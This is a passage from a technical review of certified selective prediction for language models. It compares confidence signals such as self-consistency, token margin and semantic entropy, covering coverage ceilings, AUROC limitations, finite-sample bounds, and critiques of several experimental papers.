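Recent papers reach this ordering through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem on choosing between two hypotheses. It states that, among tests with the same rate of one kind of mistake, the test with the fewest mistakes of the other kind compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, take the hypotheses to be "the answer is correct" and "the answer is wrong". The best signal is then the ratio of how common an input x is among correctly answered cases to how common it is among wrongly answered ones. By Bayes' rule,

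p(x | correct) / p(x | wrong) = [P(correct | x) / P(wrong | x)] × μ / (1 − μ)

The last factor is the same for every question, so the ratio ranks answers exactly as the probability of being correct does.

This gives conditions under which the signals that take little compute would be optimal. Heng and Soh show that the probability of the top option is an optimal signal if, for each input, it equals the chance that this option is right. That is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only requires the two to agree on average over inputs with the same confidence. The margin between the two highest raw scores is also optimal if, in addition, the remaining options have almost no probability. Temperature scaling divides every such margin by the same number, so it doesn't change how the margin ranks inputs, though it can change how the top probability ranks them. These results apply to a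 single choice among fixed options, and don't carry over to token margin averaged along a sentence, where the easy tokens can outweigh the one that matters.

Heng and Soh also estimate the ratio directly, by measuring whether an input's internal features are closer to those of training cases the model got right or those it got wrong. One version is optimal if both groups follow normal distributions. If the distributions also have the same spread, the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logistic-regression probe. A trained probe can therefore be optimal in principle, but real activations may not meet these conditions, and the weights are estimated from a limited number of labels.

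The same ideal ranking applies to the other two error targets, though the threshold changes. For the false discovery rate, *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) gives an informal derivation from the same lemma. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, select by the odds of failure and prove that this accepts the largest share of the good cases as the data grow, provided their model of the outcomes is correct. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, prove a similar large-sample result for classifiers, comparing the true probability of being correct with every other signal that has no ties. For the marginal error rate, the budget argument is even simpler, because each accepted answer adds its own chance of error to the total, so the answers with the lowest chance of error are again accepted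 first.

### A ceiling that no signal can pass

Even a signal that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one could not reach full coverage when the base error μ exceeds the target α. Call the coverage C. At least a share 1 − α of the released answers must be correct, so the system needs (1 − α)C correct answers, as a share of all questions. The model supplies only 1 − μ. Therefore

C ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − α)

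A perfect ranking reaches this ceiling by releasing all the correct answers first, then adding wrong ones until the error hits the target. Rabanser and Papernot's curve for an ideal classifier implies the same limit. Accuracy on this curve is 100% until the correct answers run out, then falls as (1 − μ)/C and crosses 1 − α at the ceiling.

| Base error μ | Ceiling at α = 10% | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
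| 20% | 89% | 84% | 82% |
| 30% | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| 50% | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 80% | 22% | 21% | 20% |

The ceiling on coverage depends heavily on the model and only slightly on the target. With a base error of 30%, tightening the target from 10% to 2% lowers a perfect signal's coverage by about six points. If a real system's coverage drops from 60% to almost zero over the same range, most of the fall must come from wrong answers near the top of the ranking or too few calibration labels.

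Operators have to estimate μ, so the ceiling also has a margin of error. Kotte corrects for this using Hoeffding's inequality. With 500 labelled answers, 30% of them wrong, and δ = 0.1, the correction raises the ceiling at a 10% target from 78% to 84%, and only the higher figure is safe to quote as a limit.

When the target is the marginal error rate, coverage can be at most 1 − μ + α, because the system can release every correct answer plus wrong answers to a fraction α of all questions. For μ = 30% and α = 10%, this maximum is 80%, close to the 78% for selective risk. A good signal still raises coverage more when the target is selective risk, because a signal that is pure noise gives no coverage under that target but 33% under the marginal one.

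### Where the rest of the coverage goes

Most signals fall well short of the ceiling. Kotte splits the smallest abstention rate that a signal allows, before any finite-sample cost, into three parts:

abstention = (μ − α) / (M − α) + dispersion gap + ordering gap

Here M is the largest loss an answer can have. When answers are either right or wrong, M is 1 and the first term, the floor, equals one minus the ceiling. A more accurate model or a looser target can lower the floor, but no signal can.

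The dispersion gap arises only with partial credit, as when a grader scores an extracted list by how many entries are right. Removing a completely wrong answer lowers the average loss more than removing a half-wrong one. In Kotte's example, losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5, and the target is 0.25. The floor on rejections is one third, but even someone who knew every loss would have to reject half the answers, so the gap is one sixth. The gap depends only on the spread of the losses, which a signal can't change.

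The remaining part is the ordering gap, the only one a better signal can shrink. It is zero when the released answers have the lowest losses. When the signal is pure noise, the gap is everything left after the other parts.

A better signal may not be able to close the ordering gap completely. In the example with three kinds of question, μ is 23.3%, so the ceiling at a 10% target is 85.2%. Ranking by the true probabilities gave 73.4%. No signal built on the same information can recover those 11.8 points, because that information doesn't show which of the hard questions the model got right. Suppose a worse signal separates out the easy questions but mixes the medium and hard ones. The mixed group is wrong 37.5% of the time, the allowance of 32 errors is enough for only 116 of its answers, and coverage falls to 51.6%. Of the 48.4% of questions withheld, 14.8 points are the floor, 11.8 come from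 missing information, and 21.8 come from using the available information poorly. Kotte's ordering gap is the sum of the last two.

Rabanser and Papernot give a longer list of causes, but they measure the shortfall in accuracy at a fixed coverage, whereas Kotte measures the shortfall in coverage at a fixed error. Rabanser and Papernot's bound has five terms: unavoidable noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, misranking, sampling error, and a remainder that includes changes in the population of questions. The bound can fail as printed, so it is better read as a checklist than as exact accounting. For example, if "yes" is the right answer to a yes-or-no task 30% of the time whatever the input, a classifier that always answers "yes" is 70 points less accurate than the ideal curve at 30% coverage, but the terms for noise, model weakness and misranking add up to only 30 points.

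They also describe checking for the avoidable part of the gap by training a second model to predict, from the first model's features, whether each answer is correct. If the second model predicts errors on new questions better than the current signal does, the signal's ranking omits usable information. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that nothing usable is missing, since the second model may have had too little data or the wrong features.

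### Two signals with the same AUROC

Papers often compare signals by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. It depends only on the order of the answers, as it should, but it averages over the whole ranking, whereas a certificate depends on the part above one threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and two signals rank them as follows:

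| Part of the ranking | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 700 correct and 60 wrong, evenly mixed | 350 correct |
| Middle | – | 350 correct and 120 wrong, evenly mixed |
| Bottom | 240 wrong | 180 wrong |

Under signal A, a correct answer always ranks above the 240 wrong answers at the bottom and ranks above each of the 60 mixed ones half the time, so AUROC is (240 + 30)/300 = 0.90. Under signal B, a correct answer always ranks above the 180 wrong answers at the bottom. Half the correct answers also rank above all 120 wrong answers in the middle, and the other half are mixed with them, so a correct answer ranks above each of those 120 with probability 0.75. AUROC is again (180 + 90)/300 = 0.90.

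At a 10% target, signal A reaches the coverage ceiling of 78%, because its mixed block is wrong 7.9% of the time, which leaves room for about 17 more wrong answers from the bottom of the ranking. Signal B ranks 350 correct answers first, but each further answer has a 25.5% chance of being wrong, so the average error reaches 10% after about 225 more, at 58% coverage. At a 5% target, signal A gives no coverage, because its error is 7.9% even at the strictest threshold, while signal B gives 44%.

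| Target | Ceiling | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 0% | 38% |
| 5% | 74% | 0% | 44% |
| 10% | 78% | 78% | 58% |
| 15% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Signal B gives more coverage at error targets below 7.9%, signal A gives more from 7.9% to 14.6%, and both reach maximum coverage above that. Which signal is better depends on the target only when both are imperfect and their risk–coverage curves cross. A signal that ranked answers by their true probability of being correct would have the highest AUROC and the highest coverage at every target.

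Another common summary is the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the average selective risk when the required coverage is chosen at random. The area is 0.108 for A and 0.085 for B. Choosing by area would therefore select B, which is the wrong choice at a 10% target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, points out that the area depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the signal ranks predictions. A perfect signal for a model that is wrong half the time has an area of 0.153, worse than either A or B. The paper therefore also reports coverage at a target risk, which is the quantity the operator needs.

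The same weakness affects methods that train a signal to rank. Jin and colleagues train a signal on pairs of one correct and one wrong judgement, with a penalty whenever the correct one fails to score higher by a set margin. They prove a bound on the share of misordered pairs among new cases. With no margin and no ties, that share is 1 − AUROC, so a good bound doesn't show whether the errors lie near the top. Franc and colleagues propose a training loss that stays within a factor of two of the area under the curve. For right-or-wrong answers without ties, this loss also depends only on AUROC and the base error, so A and B get the same value, 0.066. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods should learn the ideal ranking. With less data or a less flexible model, they may improve parts of the ranking that don't affect coverage at a strict target.

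This happened in practice when Kotte combined several signals. The combination raised AUROC in 23 of 34 cases, with an average gain of 0.004 across all 34, but certified nothing that a single signal had not already certified.

### What a finite calibration set takes away

These coverages assume that the operator knows the true error at each threshold. A test on calibration data requires the observed error to be below the target α by roughly 1.28 × √(α(1 − α)/n), where n is the number of answers above the threshold and δ is 0.1. With 500 answers above the threshold and a 10% target, the margin is 1.7 percentage points.

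The coverage lost to this margin depends on how fast errors accumulate near the threshold. Suppose the 1,000 answers are the calibration set, with errors distributed exactly as described, and the operator uses the exact binomial bound. Signal B's coverage drops from 58% to about 52% at a 10% target, and from 44% to about 41% at a 5% target. Signal A could in principle lose only about one point at 10%, because the answers just below its mixed block are all wrong and leaving out a dozen of them provides enough margin.

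The usual scan would nevertheless certify nothing for signal A. It starts with the 20 or so most confident answers, which include one or two errors. That is too many for such a small sample, so the scan stops at the first test. An operator who suspected this could choose a later starting point in advance. At a threshold that accepts 500 answers, about 40 of them wrong, A passes, and the scan can then continue to 76.5% coverage. B doesn't need a later starting point because its top answers contain no errors.

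A smaller calibration set widens the difference. With 200 labels in the same proportions, B still certifies just under 45% coverage at the 10% target. A is the ideal ranking in theory at this target, but it certifies no coverage from any starting point, because 12 errors in its block of 152 answers are too many for a sample of that size.

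## Certified experiments on extraction, classification and short answers

Kotte ran the broadest certified experiment on confidence signals, using six open-weight models: Qwen2.5 in four sizes (3, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Gemma 3 with 4 billion and Ministral with 8 billion. The eight datasets cover four kinds of task. In three datasets, the model extracts named entities, such as people and places, from a text. In another, it fills in the fields of a JSON record. Two require short factual answers, and two are multiple-choice exams from the MMLU benchmark.

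Every signal scores the model's greedy answer, so the base error is the same for all signals on a given model and dataset, and any difference between them comes from how the signals rank the answers. A wrong short answer or option has a loss of 1. Extraction tasks give partial credit, with a loss of one minus the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are right with the share of right items that the model found. For those tasks, "error" below means average loss.

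| Dataset | Task | Examples | Base error | Coverage ceiling at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Entities in news | 3,453 | 36% | 72% |
| Few-NERD | Entities in Wikipedia | 2,000 | 54% | 51% |
| WNUT-17 | Entities in social media | 1,287 | 48% | 58% |
| TriviaQA | Short answers | 1,000 | 44% | 62% |
| NQ Open | Short answers | 3,610 | 80% | 22% |
| MMLU, science | Multiple choice | 400 | 52% | 54% |
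| MMLU, humanities | Multiple choice | 400 | 33% | 74% |
| JSON-Extract | Record fields | 600 | 3% | 100% |

The base errors are averages over the five smaller models, and the ceilings follow from them.

### What the study counts

Kotte used 60% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, with δ = 0.1. A configuration is one model, dataset, signal and target. There are 179 combinations of model, dataset and signal, each with four targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%), for a total of 716 configurations. A configuration counts as certified if any threshold passes the test, regardless of the coverage at that threshold, so a certificate for 3% of the questions counts as much as one for all of them.

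The exact binomial bound only works for answers that are right or wrong, so partial credit calls for other tests. Kotte compares three:

- Hoeffding's bound, in a slightly looser version with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), certified 51 configurations.
- The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the observed variance of the losses, which makes it tighter when most answers have the same loss. It certified 72.
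- The betting test imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the average loss is below α. After an answer with loss r, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + κ(α − r). The stake κ is set before that answer is seen and is never above 0.5. If the true average loss were α or more, the game would not favour the gambler, whose chance of ever reaching 1/δ = 10 units would be at most 10%. A threshold passes if the final wealth is at least 10 under each of 22 preset orderings of the answers. This test certified 80.

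Even the highest count is only 11% of the configurations. The counts barely depend on how the data was split, averaging 53, 72 and 82 over 200 fresh splits. On the main split, no certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Kotte also tried a tighter standard bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, which certified 94 configurations.

The breakdown by task is more informative than the totals. Each cell gives the number certified under Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting.

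| Task (combinations tested at each target) | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction (22) | 0 / 9 / 12 | 9 / 17 / 19 | 18 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 20 / 21 |
| Entity extraction (81) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Short answers (40) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Multiple choice (36) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

JSON extraction accounts for 72 of the 80 certificates under the betting test, and almost any signal would produce most of them. Even a useless signal that gives every answer the same confidence, so that the model has to answer everything, would be certified at a 10% target with full coverage. With 360 calibration answers and the average JSON error of 3.3%, Hoeffding's upper bound on the error is 9.8% and Bernstein's is 6.3%. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose JSON error is 11%.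 Kotte adds that the JSON tasks are built from templates, which may have made them easier. On the other seven datasets, the betting test certified 8 of 628 configurations, none at a target of 10% or below. The counts are therefore very little evidence of which signal is best.

### Why most configurations fail with every signal

Kotte's explanation is that the base error is far above the target. That doesn't make a certificate impossible, since a perfect signal could still answer 62% of TriviaQA at a 10% target. It does mean that the signal has to separate right from wrong answers very sharply. To end up with 10% errors, a threshold must release correct answers at k times the rate at which it releases wrong ones, where

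k = [(1 − α) / α] × [μ / (1 − μ)]

At the average base errors, k is about 4.5 for MMLU humanities, 7 for TriviaQA and 37 for NQ Open.

AUROC limits how many answers can meet such a ratio. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of correct answers released against the share of wrong answers released. If errors become steadily more common as confidence falls, the curve never bends upwards, so it needs a minimum area to pass through a point where the first share is k times the second. A signal with AUROC A can therefore release at most a share k(2A − 1)/(k − 1) of the correct answers. On MMLU humanities, token likelihood has an average AUROC of 0.54, which limits it to 11% of the correct answers, or 8% coverage. That is about 19 of the 240 calibration answers, just under the scan's minimum of 20. Self-consistency, with an AUROC of 0.67, could reach at most 33% coverage.

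The results at looser targets match this explanation. At a target of 40%, Hoeffding's bound certified 28% of the combinations for entity extraction, 19% for multiple choice and 13% for short answers. The base error on NQ Open, a short-answer dataset, is still twice that target.

A more accurate model should help in the same way. On TriviaQA, the base error falls from 55% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 27% with the 72-billion-parameter one. But Kotte has no sampling results for the largest model, so the experiment doesn't show how much coverage self-consistency would have certified with the most accurate model.

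The test procedure also accounts for some of the failures. The scan begins at the strictest threshold with at least 20 accepted answers, and 20 answers are too few for any of the three tests, even if all of them are correct:

| Test | Fewest error-free answers, α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 150 | 38 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 | 71 | 36 |
| Betting | 95 | 49 | 26 |
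| Exact binomial, for comparison | 45 | 22 | 11 |

If a signal's strictest usable threshold accepts 30 answers, all correct, that threshold still fails all three tests at a 10% target. The scan then stops, and the configuration counts as uncertifiable. A finely graded signal is more likely to fail this way than self-consistency, which often starts with hundreds of unanimous answers at its top value. Whether a configuration passes therefore depends partly on how the signal's values cluster, not only on how well it ranks answers. The table also shows why Hoeffding's bound certified nothing on JSON at a 5% target: it needs 600 error-free answers, and the calibration set has 360.

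### How well each signal ranks answers

The certified counts don't show which signals are better, so Kotte's evidence for comparing them is mostly AUROC, averaged over models. Self-consistency has the highest AUROC on seven of the eight datasets, reaching 0.82 on TriviaQA but only 0.60 on MMLU science. The table covers all the signals on the other six datasets.

| Signal | CoNLL | Few-NERD | WNUT | NQ Open | MMLU humanities | JSON |
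|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Token likelihood | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Self-consistency | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Lowest agreement on any entity or field | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – | – | 0.73 |

The two token signals perform close to guessing on entity extraction but are the best two signals on JSON, possibly because a model often loses credit on entities by missing a name. Token signals average over the tokens the model wrote, so a missing name adds no uncertain token to the average. Repeated samples can reveal the omission if some of them include the name.

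On JSON, an operator would do better with token margin, which needs no extra model calls, than with ten extra samples. The choice matters least on this dataset, because most of the models can answer everything and still meet a 10% error target.

### What is known about coverage by signal

Kotte doesn't report certified coverage for each signal. The closest figures are for uncertified thresholds, which Kotte chose to maximize coverage while keeping the observed calibration error within 10%. Averaged over the five smaller models and all eight datasets, coverage was 15.4% with self-consistency, 13.2% with an entropy signal and 13.1% with token margin.

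JSON is one of the eight datasets, so answering all of it would contribute 12.5 points to each of these averages. If the models did answer nearly all of it, they answered only about 3% of the questions on the other seven datasets with self-consistency, and under 1% with either of the other two signals. Self-consistency's large lead in AUROC would then mean two or three more points of coverage at this target. Without a certificate, the thresholds missed the target on test data in 7.5% of cases for self-consistency and token margin, and in 12.5% for entropy.

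A worked example in the appendix reports certified coverage for one named signal, self-consistency. At a 30% error target, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 222 TriviaQA calibration answers, about 37% of the total, and 21.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 29.8% on the error, just inside the target. The Bernstein and betting tests both failed, although the exact binomial bound would have been about 26%. Self-consistency can therefore give a useful certificate for a model that is wrong on 55% of the questions, but at an error rate that few applications would accept.

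Another appendix table gives coverage for the best signal on each dataset, without naming the signal. The values come from an earlier run in which some thresholds had no certificate. With the 14-billion Qwen model on TriviaQA, coverage was 1% at a 10% error target and 65% at a 15% target. A signal with a large block of tied answers at the top would be expected to produce such a jump. Averaging coverage over many models and datasets can hide these jumps.

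Kotte's saved data contain a confidence value and a loss for every example, so calculating certified coverage for each signal would require no new model runs. That calculation would be the most useful addition to this study.

### Combining the signals

If repeated samples and token probabilities carry different information, combining them should rank answers better than using either alone. Kotte tested this with a logistic regression that used all the available signals to predict whether an answer's loss would be within the target. Kotte trained the regression on half of the calibration data and used the other half for certification.

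The gain in AUROC averaged 0.004, but individual results ranged from a gain of 0.062 to a loss of 0.154. The largest loss occurred with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU humanities, where the regression had only about 120 training examples and overfitted. An earlier version of the study trained the regression on the calibration data and reported an average gain of 0.026, so most of that gain came from reusing the labels.

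On the same data, the combined signal had 0, 0 and 2 certificates under the three tests, compared with 7, 8 and 13 for the best single signal. A single signal also passed in both cases where the combined signal did, but coverage there was about 1.9 percentage points higher with the combined signal.

The design of the comparison weakens this evidence against combining signals. Both the combination and the single signals had half the usual calibration data, and the single-signal count takes the best of up to five signals. The scan may also have hurt the combination, because a weighted mix that includes token probabilities breaks up the large ties that give self-consistency enough answers at the start of the scan. The result does show that using a few hundred labels to combine signals barely improved the ranking. An operator with a labelled set of this size would probably do better to use all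 of it for calibration.

### Is semantic entropy really this weak?

Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA in this study, which is close to chance. Kotte attributes this to the exact-match grouping of the samples. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because self-consistency also depends on matching answers in the same ten samples and reaches 0.82. Both signals are at their highest confidence when all ten samples match the model's main answer, and at or near their lowest when all ten differ from one another. They can disagree in intermediate cases, or when the samples agree on a different answer from the main one, but those differences seem too small to explain a gap of 0.30.

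The multiple-choice results give another reason for doubt. Option letters have no synonyms, so grouping answers by exact string should lose nothing compared with grouping them by meaning. Yet semantic entropy scores 0.48 on MMLU humanities, while self-consistency scores 0.67.

String grouping works well in other experiments. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) tested eight open-weight models on six tasks, including TriviaQA and NQ Open, and grouped short answers by exact match after lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. Semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.78 over the six tasks. On the two short-answer datasets, switching from string matching to entailment lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that TriviaQA answers are mostly single words or very short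 phrases. There is therefore little rewording for entailment to detect.

Other results on TriviaQA are also much higher than Kotte's. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports 0.79, whether the entropy uses the model's probabilities or only counts of samples. Phillips and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.88 across four small models, two of which (Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B) match Kotte's in family and size.

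One contrary set of results comes from *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review with its own experiments, which found only 0.54 to 0.62 on TriviaQA for three models, including GPT-5.2. But the likelihood signal it used for comparison did no better, at 0.505 with a Llama model, so something about the set-up seems to have made correctness hard to predict in general. In Kotte's study, self-consistency computed from the same samples predicted correctness well.

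Tied scores don't explain the gap either. When the samples for each question all fall into a single group, semantic entropy is always zero and its AUROC is exactly 0.50, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) confirms on such questions. But self-consistency would also tie on nearly all of them.

A difference in how the text was processed for the two signals would explain more. If self-consistency was computed on cleaned-up answers and semantic entropy on raw outputs, stray punctuation or an added explanation could put almost every sample in its own group, leaving the entropy nearly constant. JSON outputs have a fixed format with less room for such variation, and the gap between the two signals shrinks to about 0.05 for them. This is a guess, but a fault in the computation seems more likely than a real weakness of semantic entropy on short answers. Kotte's low figures are therefore a poor reason to rule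 out semantic entropy.

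## Certified experiments on question answering that change only the signal

In Kotte's experiment, most certificates failed with every signal, so the counts couldn't show which signal leaves the most coverage. Several question-answering studies used looser targets or easier questions, and their certificates usually passed. They mostly report retention, which is the share of a model's correct answers that the system releases. If μ is the base error and r is the error rate among released answers, then

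coverage = retention × (1 − μ) / (1 − r)

Two signals applied to the same answers at the same error rate therefore rank in the same order by either measure. With μ = 25% and r = 5%, releasing half of the correct answers means answering 39% of the questions.

### Graded similarity against counts of groups

Gui and colleagues made an early comparison of signals in 2024, using two models that are now old, OPT-13B and Llama 2 13B. They generated 20 answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and controlled the false discovery rate. They fitted a logistic regression to one signal at a time. A regression with a single input can reverse the order of the answers but can't otherwise change it, so the results reflect each signal's own ranking. Each run used 2,000 labelled questions, 600 of them for calibration.

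Some of their signals replace the yes-or-no grouping of samples with a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. One choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words in both. "Stockholm" and "Stockholm, Sweden" share one word of two, so their similarity is 0.5. Three signals use these pairwise values:

- The degree measure becomes the average similarity over all pairs, counting each sample's similarity to itself. For the earlier ten samples about the 1912 Olympics, Jaccard similarity gives 0.48, midway between the values for exact strings and for groups by meaning.
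- EigV is a continuous version of the number of groups, computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, it equals 2 / (1 + s), which is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they have nothing in common, and 1.33 for the two Stockholm answers.
- Eccentricity uses the same network to give each sample a position in space, then measures how far the samples lie from their centre.

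With OPT-13B, the degree measure and eccentricity retained the most correct answers when they used Jaccard similarity. The number of groups and self-verification retained the fewest. The order was similar with Llama 2. The number of groups is a crude signal because it ignores group sizes, so a 9–1 split and a 5–5 split both count as two groups.

More surprisingly, shared words worked better than a model trained to judge entailment. The correctness labels may have helped, because Gui and colleagues marked an answer right if it shared enough words with the reference answer. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because Jaccard similarity also did best in their experiment on chest X-ray reports, where a report counted as correct if at least 12 of 14 medical findings matched a radiologist's.

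Later work also favours graded similarity. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) certified selective risk at δ = 5% for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset with five options per question. EigV had the best overall retention, ahead of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, but the way retention was scored makes the size of any lead hard to interpret.

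### How the scoring of retention can mislead

Wang, Duan and colleagues split the data into calibration and test halves 100 times and averaged the results. If the observed error on the test half exceeded the target, they recorded a retention of zero for that split. This penalizes valid certificates, because sampling noise can push the observed test error above the target even when the true error is below it. With equal halves and δ = 5%, the observed test error should exceed the target in about 12% of splits when the exact binomial bound is used.

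At a 25% target on CommonsenseQA with Vicuna 13B, the system retained 92% of correct answers with Hoeffding's bound and 79% with the exact bound. On the same calibration data, Hoeffding's bound can never accept an answer that the exact bound rejects, so it could not normally retain more. It did here because a looser bound leaves a wider margin and so gets fewer zeros.

Procedures that control only the average error can score much lower under this rule, because their observed error may exceed the target in about half of the splits. With Qwen2.5 14B on CommonsenseQA at a 15% target, Wang, Duan and colleagues report 85% retention for their own procedure and 49% for the one by Gui and colleagues. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, reports 97% for the exact bound in the same setting and 98% for a new rule that aims to control average error. Scoring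 12% of splits as zero would lower the 97% to 85%, and scoring half of them as zero would lower the 98% to 49%, so the scoring rule could account for the entire gap between 85% and 49%.

The same problem affects comparisons between signals. A signal with large blocks of tied answers often has to stop well below the error target, which makes zeros less likely. EigV's lead could come from better ranking, fewer zeros, or both.

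### Option probabilities against sampled answers

Wang, Aniri and colleagues ran the clearest test of token probabilities against sampling. They tested seven models on 10,000 CommonsenseQA questions, half of which were used for calibration. Each model answered with a single option letter. The signal was the entropy over the five options, computed once from the probabilities the model assigned to them and once from how often each option appeared in 20 samples.

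Their rule accepts as many answers as possible while allowing at most αk − 1 errors among the k accepted calibration answers. With 200 accepted answers and a 10% target, it allows 19 errors, whereas the exact test at δ = 0.1 allows 14. The table gives retention in percent, first for option probabilities and then for samples. A dash means no threshold met the target.

| Model | 15% target | 20% target | 25% target |
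|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.2 / – | 92.3 / – | 100 / 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.9 / – | 72.9 / 69.5 | 84.7 / 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 / – | 98.0 / 97.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.5 / – | 38.2 / – | 53.6 / – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7 / 76.8 | 88.4 / 87.0 | 96.8 / 96.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 51.1 / – | 66.6 / – | 82.1 / 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.7 / 97.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Where both signals met the error target, using samples instead of option probabilities reduced coverage by at most 3.4 points. The signals differed more in which targets they could meet. Option probabilities met the 15% target for all seven models, while samples met it for only two.

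The sampling settings probably explain much of this. Wang, Aniri and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If one option has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only one left, so all 20 samples must agree. An answer with probability 0.91 then ties with one at 0.9999 however many samples are drawn, whereas option probabilities still rank the second higher.

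The small differences in the table are less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B at a 15% target, the paper's separate count of accepted correct answers implies 83% retention instead of 79%. That count gives a base error of about 25% and therefore a coverage ceiling of 88%, compared with actual coverage of 72.5%.

The proof of the guarantee behind these figures also has a gap. It treats the threshold as fixed when it swaps the new question with the calibration questions, although the rule sets the threshold using the calibration answers. Suppose the signal is pure noise, the base error is 30% and the target is 10%. In 2.8% of calibration sets, the ten most confident answers will all be correct, which is enough for the rule to accept some answers. The answers the system then releases will be wrong 30% of the time, although the theorem puts the limit at 10%. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed a case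 in which this kind of shortcut fails. In the experiments, the average test error stayed below the target wherever the rule found a threshold, so the comparison of signals is still informative.

### More samples, and a lenient grader

Wang, Aniri and colleagues also varied the number of samples used to compute semantic entropy, using Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. At a 10% target, retention rose from 72.7% with five samples to 78.3% with ten and 80.3% with twenty. At a 20% target, it rose only from 95.5% with five samples to 96.5% with twenty. More samples therefore helped more at the stricter target, where most of the gain came from going from five samples to ten.

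With five samples, the exact binomial bound also gave 72.7% retention, the same as the more permissive rule. Five samples can split into groups in only seven ways, so both procedures probably stopped at the edge of the same block of tied scores. Similarly, Wang, Duan and colleagues saw no loss on TriviaQA when they cut the samples from ten to five. The finer ranking from extra samples often doesn't help under a stricter certificate.

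The TriviaQA results depend heavily on how answers are graded. For the figures at different sample counts, an answer was marked right only if it and the reference entailed each other. Another experiment marked an answer right if a text-embedding model gave it a similarity of at least 0.6 to the reference, and it grouped the samples by the same standard. Retention for Llama 3.1 8B at a 10% target was practically 100% in that experiment, compared with 78.3% under the entailment grader.

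Under the embedding grader, Qwen2.5 3B retained 99.9% of its correct answers at an 8% target, so its base error can hardly have been much above 8%, whereas Kotte measured 55% on TriviaQA for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Differences in prompts and questions are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The embedding grader probably accepted many wrong answers, perhaps because a wrong name can be close to the right one in embedding space. Near-complete retention in this experiment is weak evidence for semantic entropy, because almost any signal would meet the target with a grader that marks almost every answer right.

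### The claim of 77% coverage at a 2% target

*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) reports that, at a 2% error target, a model using its signal answers 77.0% of questions on average across eight datasets. The best of ten other signals and methods reaches 67.0%.

The signal compares the model's token probabilities with those of a simpler baseline distribution, called a skeleton. A token's lift is the logarithm of its probability under the model minus the logarithm of its probability under the skeleton. If the model gives the gene name "BRCA1" a probability of 0.10 and the skeleton gives it 0.01, the lift is 2.3. A common word like "the" has a lift near zero. The method replaces negative lifts with zero, caps large ones at 12 and averages them over the answer. A high average means the answer is specific to the question,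 but it can still be wrong.

By the ceiling formula, 77% coverage at a 2% target requires an average base error of at most 24.5%. The paper gives no base accuracies to check this against. On NQ-Open, the reported coverage of 82.1% requires the model to be right on at least 80.5% of questions. Kotte's five smaller models were wrong on 80% of the questions in that dataset. Akter and colleagues used GPT-4 there, a stronger model, but even the 62.1% coverage reported for their weakest alternative, summed log-likelihood, would need 61% accuracy.

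The calibration procedure can't guarantee the promised error rate either. It sets the threshold at the average lift on the calibration answers minus a statistical margin. It uses neither correctness labels nor the 2% target, so the threshold would be the same for a 20% target, or if every answer were wrong. The main theorem bounds the average lift but doesn't connect lift to errors. For the competing methods, Akter and colleagues tuned thresholds to about 2% error on validation data, which doesn't certify that rate.

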